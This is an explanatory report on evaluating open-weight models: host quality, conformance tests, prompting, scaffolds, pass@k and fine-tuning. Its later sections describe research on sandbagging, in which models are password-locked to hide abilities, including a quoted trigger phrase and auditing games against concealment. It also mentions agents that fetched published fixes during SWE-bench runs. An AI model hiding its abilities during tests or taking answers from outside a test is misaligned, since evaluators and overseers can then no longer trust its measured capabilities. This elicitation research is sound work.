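
### Differences between hosts

Epoch AI measured how much the choice of host matters by running five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through various hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. It also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, in which a model serves a simulated customer. GLM-4.6 played both parts, so a faulty host could affect either side of the conversation.

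Scores differed between hosts for every model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives approximate GPQA Diamond scores for GLM-4.6 of 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the output limit. A few answers timed out after ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.

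Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong. The scores therefore measured reliability as well as quality, and a host that scored below 40% may have answered well whenever it answered. For its published benchmark results, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no failed requests remain. A casual user would notice a refused request but could easily mistake a cut-off answer for the best the model can do.

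Hosts served GLM-4.6, which was then new, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This comparison covers only one new model, but Epoch AI says other releases have followed the same pattern, with hosts fixing bugs over time. Spot checks run on release day are therefore likely to use the model's worst hosting. The same faults can make open models look further behind closed ones than they are.

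Some differences come from the interface a program uses to send requests to the model. Most hosts accept Chat Completions, a standard format that OpenAI introduced. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. A likely reason is the handling of reasoning text. *Standardized Reasoning Content* explains that the standard did not cover this text, so each host decided what to do with it. If a program drops the model's reasoning after each turn, the model has to continue a long task without its earlier working. The 23-point difference is the developer's own figure for one model on one test, but a short chat would not show how a model performs on this kind of task.

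In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began regularly comparing hosts with a reference, which is its own copy of the official weights run as the developer recommends. It tests tool use, hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents, weights the three equally, and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the reference's. Every host runs at its highest reasoning level and output limit. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 still got half the reference score or less on the academic questions because their output limits cut the reasoning short. On the tool-use test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled tool calls differently. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

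By October, seven hosts had results for both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b on the pages where Artificial Analysis compares providers:

| Host | GLM-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 100% | 97% |
| Parasail | 98% | 98% |
| Novita | 98% | 91% |
| CoreWeave | 97% | 98% |
| Together AI | 97% | 77% |
| Scaleway | 75% | 97% |
| DeepInfra | 73% | 84% and 97% (two services) |

A host that serves one model well may serve another badly. The number format is also a poor guide to the score. Nebius, Parasail and DeepInfra all served GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, but their scores ranged from 73% to 100%. Hosts may still serve a model badly long after its release. More than a year after gpt-oss-120b came out, Artificial Analysis still scored it at only 72% of the reference on Google's service. Amazon's service, among the weakest in August 2025, had by then reached 101%.

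Occasionally, the host may not be running the model it names. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit of 11 platforms that resell access to models. The audit used the limits of each model's knowledge as a fingerprint and flagged 12 of 42 services as inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of the 12 were advertised as expensive closed models from Anthropic, and the other two as GLM-4.7, on two of the five platforms that offered it. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on every platform. The researchers measured most services only once, so some of the flags could be errors.

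### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether a set-up runs a model as its developer intended. OpenAI published one for gpt-oss, with the guide "Verifying gpt-oss implementations". The test includes ordinary benchmarks and checks that a host has implemented the tool-call format correctly. Willison describes in *TIL* how he ran the AIME 2025 part on a laptop with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. He first had to raise the program's default limit on conversation length, and the run took about three and a half hours.

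Moonshot's first test for Kimi K2 focused on tools. It sends a host the same requests that Moonshot has sent to its own service, then compares when each of them called a tool. The main measure is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls made where the official service also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made. The repaired vLLM copy had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, which gives an F1 of 84%. Even a faultless host would probably not reach 100%, because sampling means the same model may call a tool on one run and not on the next. The test therefore also checks whether each call follows the required format, which has a clear right answer. The repaired copy scored only 76% on that check.

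Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. The first, described in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, sends forbidden sampling settings, such as a wrong temperature, which a correct host must reject. A five-minute test of reading text in images then catches major faults, and a further test checks how the host prepares images. The next check uses AIME 2025 because its long answers expose memory bugs and quantization losses that short questions miss. The last two checks cover tool calls and software engineering. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is practical for a hosting company but not for most spot-checkers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before release.

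### Reproducing a known score

Where no conformance test exists, a tester can first try to reproduce a published score. This takes less data than measuring an ability from scratch. Both scores use the same questions, so of the two kinds of noise that Miller separates, only the randomness of the sampled answers remains:

SE = √(E[σ²] / (K × n))

If a tester runs the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond four times and the average variance of a single answer is 0.1, the standard error is 1.1 points. If the published score is an average over many runs, a shortfall of five points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should then look for a fault before running anything new.

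A tester can check a host against a published score only if the score comes with its settings. Without them, the tester can't tell a faulty host from a difference in method. Moonshot, for example, reports 98.4% for Kimi K2.6 on AIME 2025 and states the temperature, the top-p, the output limit (98,304 tokens) and the number of runs (32). Epoch AI says that trying to replicate known scores through outside hosts is laborious and one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long.

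Matching the reference score on one test does not show that a set-up works properly on others. Together AI reached the top score for gpt-oss-120b on AIME in 2025 but only 77% of the reference score on the 2026 index, which includes tool use and long documents. Its service may have changed between the two tests, which could also explain the difference. Either way, someone who plans to test an agent needs to reproduce a score on a test that involves tools.

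### Publishing the configuration

Artificial Analysis publishes the configuration of its reference copies in enough detail for others to rebuild them. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the list includes:

- the exact revision of the weights and their number format
- the type and number of graphics processors
- the inference engine, its version and its launch settings, including the parsers for reasoning and tool calls
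- the maximum length of prompt and answer together, 458,752 tokens
- the temperature (1.0), top-p (1.0) and reasoning effort ("max")
- whether the program passes earlier reasoning back to the model, which it does

Someone who tests a hosted model can't see most of these details, but can report the host, the interface, the request settings and the number of failed or cut-off answers. The date also matters, since Azure's score rose 13 points within days while the weights stayed the same.

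## Getting more from a model with prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Once a model runs as its developer intended, a tester can often raise its score without changing the weights. The tester can add examples to the prompt, let the model write more before it answers, connect it to other software, or give it several tries. Most of these methods date from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since trained their models to do by default much of what once required special prompts, so older estimates of the gains may no longer apply.

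### Worked examples

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 (2020) scored higher with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. They estimate that the longer prompts multiplied the computation per answer by 5 to 50.

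Strong models now gain much less from examples in the prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples rarely improved such models' reasoning and mainly showed them the answer format. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tests how well models sort texts into categories, four examples typically raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1–3%. The small open-weight Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but it lost about 4% on one test, possibly because it followed the examples too closely.

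Examples still help when a task is unfamiliar and the model has to answer without much reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave three closed models a puzzle about positions in a network of fruit names, with reasoning switched off or set to low. All three improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 of them.

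### Step-by-step reasoning and reasoning budgets

In 2022, researchers at Google added the reasoning behind each answer to the worked examples, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Others then found that just adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks, though *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that it often helped less than a prompt written for the task. Writing out the steps lets the model build on intermediate results, as in the Web of Lies puzzles. Davidson and colleagues report that on the school mathematics test GSM8K, this method improved the score of a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did, though the answers were up to ten times as long.

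*To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, and found that chain-of-thought prompting gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models did almost as well when they answered directly, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Current reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so telling them to is mostly redundant. The tester can still change the reasoning budget through an effort setting or a token limit. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), accuracy in reasoning models tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the compute they use. If doubling the budget adds three points, gaining another three requires doubling it again.

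*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why extra computation helps more on some tasks than on others. It helps most when a model can find a correct line of reasoning but doesn't do so every time. A model that is far too weak mostly repeats its failures, and a strong one has already solved most of the questions. A tester who sees no gain from extra computation on very easy or very hard questions has therefore learned little about its effect on moderately hard ones.

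### Tools and scaffolds

Tools can do work that a model does badly by itself. A model that can run code doesn't need to multiply large numbers token by token, and one that can search the web can find facts missing from its training data. A scaffold runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, runs the tool the model selects, adds the result to the conversation, and prompts the model for the next step. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.

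The loop helps because the model can try something, read the error message and correct itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, under an unproven assumption about computational complexity, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that a model with only a short chain of reasoning cannot.

The main drawback of a scaffold is that each step usually sends the whole conversation to the model again. Scaffolds also add their own instructions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured these instructions at about 800 tokens per step for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with one command-line tool, and 16,600 for Anthropic's product Claude Code.

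A badly connected scaffold can make a capable model score poorly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. But tools can inflate a score by supplying the answer. Liu and Han used SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems from open-source software projects that a model must solve by changing the code so that tests pass. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

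### How much the scaffold changes the score

Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores for older models varied more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%.

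Most such comparisons use a single run of each combination, so some of the difference is noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs. Noise of this size can explain a 3-point gap but can't easily explain a 15-point one.

Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models, six of them from Chinese developers, in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun. Changing the model altered the result on 26%. Four models also attempted the easier tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were reliably below five points.

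The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. Some of its responses hit the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when that happens, but OpenCode doesn't. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the easier ones.

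*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows a similar pattern on 642 programming tasks. The table gives the share that three open-weight models solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on token use and cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. In Liu and Han's tests on the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved.

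Evidence from outside programming is mixed. *BankerToolBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking tasks in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality but a substantial one on running time. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of five models on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in which changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by up to 28 points. Gaps of 11 or 15 points are no longer typical of strong models on programming tasks, but a tester can't assume that any particular model and scaffold work well together.

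### The machine that the agent works on

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much these resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks take place on a command line. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Its system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's allowed brief excesses.

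Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. Crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points. Most of the gain in score came after the limit passed three times the recommended level. Up to that point, extra resources prevented crashes, but the model still failed most of the tasks that no longer crashed. With more resources than that, the model could use approaches that had been impossible under the tighter limits.

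On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large software packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that work with little memory, while a generous one favours models that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

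The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises doubting leads of less than 3 points unless both models ran on matching, documented set-ups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since fixed tasks with resource mismatches, and Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* credits the study's author with the method for setting that version's limits. Someone who tries an agent on a laptop may have the same problem without noticing, because a failure caused by running out of memory can look like a failure by the model.

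### Several attempts and pass@k

A model that fails once may succeed on a later try. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It follows from the formula for a run of failures. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The tester doesn't know p, and using the observed success rate instead gives an answer that is too low on average. This is because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

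Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator without this bias. The tester makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c that succeed. Suppose someone now draws k of these attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

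estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The probability that all k attempts in a given set fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The estimator averages over every set of k attempts, so its expected value is exactly the true pass@k.

If 2 of 20 attempts succeed, the estimates are

pass@1 = 1 − 18/20 = 10%

pass@5 = 1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 45%

The biased method gives 41% for pass@5. Neither figure is precise, because two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 30%, which puts pass@5 between about 13% and 83%.

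For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates pass@k for each problem and then averages. Two models with the same average pass@1 can have different average pass@5 scores. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest scores 10% on both. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@5 is 41%.

Repeated attempts help only if they differ. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one small model was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. Shortening each attempt can also help, because it leaves tokens for more attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that many answers without long reasoning were more likely to include a correct one than fewer answers with long reasoning, when both used a similar number of tokens.

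### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k measures usable capability only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. Programmers can often run tests, and mathematicians can use a proof checker if the model writes its proof in a formal language. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each software repair problem in SWE-bench Lite. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. This result depended on tests that could check each repair, which a programmer with a new bug may not have.

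Without such a check, a high pass@k may partly reflect luck. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@5 of 76%. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model from 2023, solved 0.27% of mathematics problems on the first attempt but 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. They checked only the final answers, which are often short numbers, so some of those successes were probably accidental. Repeated attempts don't always help. In the same study, no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

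The simplest way to choose without a check is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that a majority of k attempts is right (for odd k) is

P = Σⱼ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where the sum runs over every j above k/2. With nine votes, a success rate of 60% becomes 73%, but a rate of 40% becomes 27%. Voting thus makes a model more consistent, and more reliably wrong on questions where its favourite answer is wrong.

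With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives an example with 16 attempts, each of which has a 30% chance of being right and a 10% chance of producing no answer. Voting picks the right answer 7.4% of the time if every error is the same wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if the errors are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers. The chance that the right answer appears at least once is the same in both cases.

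More votes therefore stop improving accuracy long before pass@k levels off. Li and Li analysed public data in which Llama-3-70B answered competition-style mathematics problems. As attempts increased from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the accuracy of voting stayed near 60%.

In best-of-n selection, a program or another model scores all n attempts, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring one instead of taking a vote. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem from one of their programming models, at least one attempt passed the tests for 77.5% of problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest average probability per token under the model solved only 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt.

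A language model can also judge which answer to choose. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared methods on 81,390 sets of eight answers. Picking an answer at random was right 42.5% of the time, and majority voting was right 63.8% of the time. When the correct answer was present but in the minority, the judge's first choice did better than voting on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. When correct answers already dominated, using the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

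A tester should therefore report the result of the selection method separately from pass@k. For a safety evaluation, a high pass@k can matter even without a reliable selector, because a malicious user may be able to try each answer. Trying them all is easier when the answers are attempts to break into a computer than when they are instructions that take weeks to carry out.

### Compute-equivalent gain

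Gains on different tests are hard to compare. Five more points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than five more on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common unit by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with a method, and a model without the method would need computation C′ to reach the same score, then

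compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The two PaLM models in the GSM8K comparison had trained on the same amount of text, so their training computation was proportional to their size. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was therefore about 540/62, or 9. Other methods compare as follows, with most of the gains being lower bounds:

| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
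| Worked examples | SuperGLUE | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | more than 9 | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | Programming | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | Mathematics | more than 26 | 200 times |

This 2023 survey is the source of the common claim that such methods are worth 5 to 20 times more training. It found a gain above 5 for most of the methods and above 20 for some, so the common claim misstates two lower bounds as a range. The survey also included methods that fine-tune the model, and the verifier in the table needed its own training.

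Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They took their numbers from the papers that introduced the methods, and the tests in those papers may have favored the methods. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. They found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. Applying the old range to a model that already reasons by default would count some of the improvement twice.

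Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) gives a more recent estimate. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training computation to benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much more computation an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. GPT-4o would need about 9 times as much to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Roughly half of the gain came from extra training and half from longer thinking, so only part of it is available to someone who leaves the weights unchanged. This split is based on two Claude models and assumes that one is the other with reasoning training added. Epoch AI also found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked.

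Both estimates are for models that are now old. The 2026 scaffold studies report points and costs instead, and their results give no reason to expect the same multiple for every model.

### One standard scaffold or the best for each model

An evaluator comparing models has a reason to run them all in the same scaffold, because otherwise a difference in score could come from the scaffold. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for this purpose, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model can turn into tuning it to the test. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best current systems can do.

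The choice of scaffold can change a score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Comparing the second score with an open-weight model's score in the standard scaffold would give the closed model an advantage of almost ten points. Leaderboards often mix scaffolds like this. In the main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, most Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' own products, while the open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent. The benchmark therefore reports each score for the combination of model, effort setting and scaffold.

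However, a standard scaffold can favor some models over others. On Liu and Han's easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 8.5 points in Claude Code but by only 3.5 in OpenCode. Developers can also train a model to work with a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

The choice of scaffold affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models in different scaffolds, using a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing models in several scaffolds if the aim is to judge the models themselves.

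Adding more features to the standard scaffold won't necessarily make it fairer. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), models tied when the scaffold handled every critical step. Differences appeared when the models had to do everything themselves, but the weakest failed at mechanical tasks such as copying out the final records, which obscured how well they made the decisions being tested.

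An evaluator with enough time can report both kinds of result. For the first, the evaluator runs every model in the same few scaffolds, with at least one rerun. For the second, the evaluator spends equal effort looking for the best scaffold for each model, and chooses it on tasks separate from the scored ones, for the same reason as with the best prompt. For an open-weight model, the second score is closer to what determined users could achieve.

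## Fine-tuning as a test of what a model can do

Prompts, tools and repeated attempts leave a model's weights unchanged, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change them by training it further. A test of the released version therefore doesn't show the limit of what users will be able to do with the model. A company might fine-tune it on its own documents, while someone else might fine-tune it to cause harm. For this reason, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release.

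### Two ways to train a model further

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The training software runs the model on a prompt and records the probability it gives to each token of the demonstrated answer. The loss for that answer is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t of the answer. A token with a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with a probability of 80% adds only 0.22. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through all the demonstrations is called an epoch.

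Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A method called LoRA uses less by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it might train one grid of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. It then trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can produce better answers than any demonstration the tester has, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 94% chance of producing no correct answer in 640 attempts, in which case training has no success to reinforce.

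### Models with a known hidden ability

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the tester doesn't know whether better training would have reached 80%. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and checking how much of it a method recovers. *Password-locked models*, an early post from Redwood Research, proposed doing this with a password. It aimed to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

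In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code. For programming, they took a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was good at the task and trained it on two sets of answers. If the prompt contained the phrase "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", the model learned to give strong answers. If the phrase was missing or the prompt contained a different one, it learned to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model.

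The password provides a ground truth because it shows what the model can still do. The researchers could therefore measure how much of the hidden ability a tester without the password recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 46% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

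On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on demonstrations from one subject also recovered hidden performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

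The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, it scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below its own score with the password. Evaluators may face the same problem when they test for abilities beyond those of the available experts.

When they lacked good demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning. In one method, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, the software kept the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. The researchers repeated this process 50 times. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model, imitating Pythia-1B, performed so poorly that it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

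### When the result depends on the lock

These models were locked by a short period of fine-tuning, which may be easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, but both kinds eventually unlocked with a small amount of data.

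*The Elicitation Game*, which Hofstätter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared several elicitation methods on models whose abilities had been hidden in one of two ways. Some models had ordinary password locks, and others had been trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. The study ranked fine-tuning above few-shot prompting and prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. It also tested steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), steering failed on multiple-choice questions, and only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability to write code.

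Later work has weakened the finding about steering but not the one about fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes a method that inserts internal activity from a reference into the locked model, without training. The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, changing the internal activity recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* still described supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

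Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested elicitation against opponents who were trying to defeat it. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which had password locks, and another team had to identify those two. The harmless models had habits, such as using double negatives, that made them look suspicious.

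Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting was particularly misleading because apparently unrelated prompts improved some harmless models at least as much as the locked ones. The team then fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration from a Claude model and classified two of the five correctly. It ran out of time to train on tasks that involved tools, so it missed one locked model, Oak. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of the right task would have fully unlocked both locked models.

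The locked model Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on demonstrations of almost any of them improved its performance on the others. Oak, which was also locked, underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles, and training it on demonstrations of other tasks had almost no effect on its performance there. An evaluator who has no demonstrations of a task could therefore miss a hidden ability like Oak's.

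Taylor and colleagues also trained models to stop refusing requests, but saw no improvement in any of them. This method had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. They point out that the earlier studies often used training material much closer to the test.

### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The main objection to fine-tuning as a test is that it may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. Someone checking whether a release-day verdict was wrong needs to tell the two apart. A safety evaluator cares about both, because a malicious user benefits from a newly taught skill as much as from a hidden one. The distinction still affects the evaluator's estimate of the resources such a user would need. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people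 with few resources may be able to draw out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one requires more information.

A tester can't tell from the training method alone whether fine-tuning brought out an existing capability or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on very good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original state may only make existing behaviour more frequent. The tester needs other evidence, and three kinds are available.

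The number of training examples is the easiest to check. One demonstration contains too little information to teach a model to program, so if training on it makes the model much better at many different programming problems, the model must already have had most of the skill. But one example can be enough to teach something simple. In the auditing game, a single demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

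Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measure, the excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model learns from it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed from the training data. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, for a loss of 2 bits per question, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples lowers the loss to 0.2 bits. The EDL is about 5 bits if the loss drops to that level after three examples, and about 900 bits if it falls steadily over all 1,000. The final scores would be similar, but the rapid drop looks much more like a skill that was already present.

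A low EDL isn't proof either. Donoway and colleagues use simple artificial cases to show that one example can resolve a lot of uncertainty about an underlying rule, and that learning the answer format causes a brief early improvement separate from gaining the skill.

Gains on unrelated tasks are a second kind of evidence that a model already had an ability before fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics and found that demonstrations in one improved the other. Programming examples contain few mathematical solutions to copy, so they probably didn't teach the model the mathematics. A lack of transfer is harder to interpret. The tic-tac-toe demonstration taught a trick that was useless on other tasks, but training on other tasks also failed to bring out Oak's hidden ability.

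The third check is to fine-tune a control model, one known to lack the hidden skill, on the same examples. If the control model improves just as much, the examples may be teaching the skill. As a different control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on poor answers from the weak model. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small part of the recovery came from training itself, but good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

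In the auditing game, models with no lock also improved after one demonstration:

| Model | Locked? | Test | Gain with password | Gain after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Yes | Computer-security puzzles | 13 points | about 35 points |
| Baobab | No | GPQA Diamond | – | 10 points |
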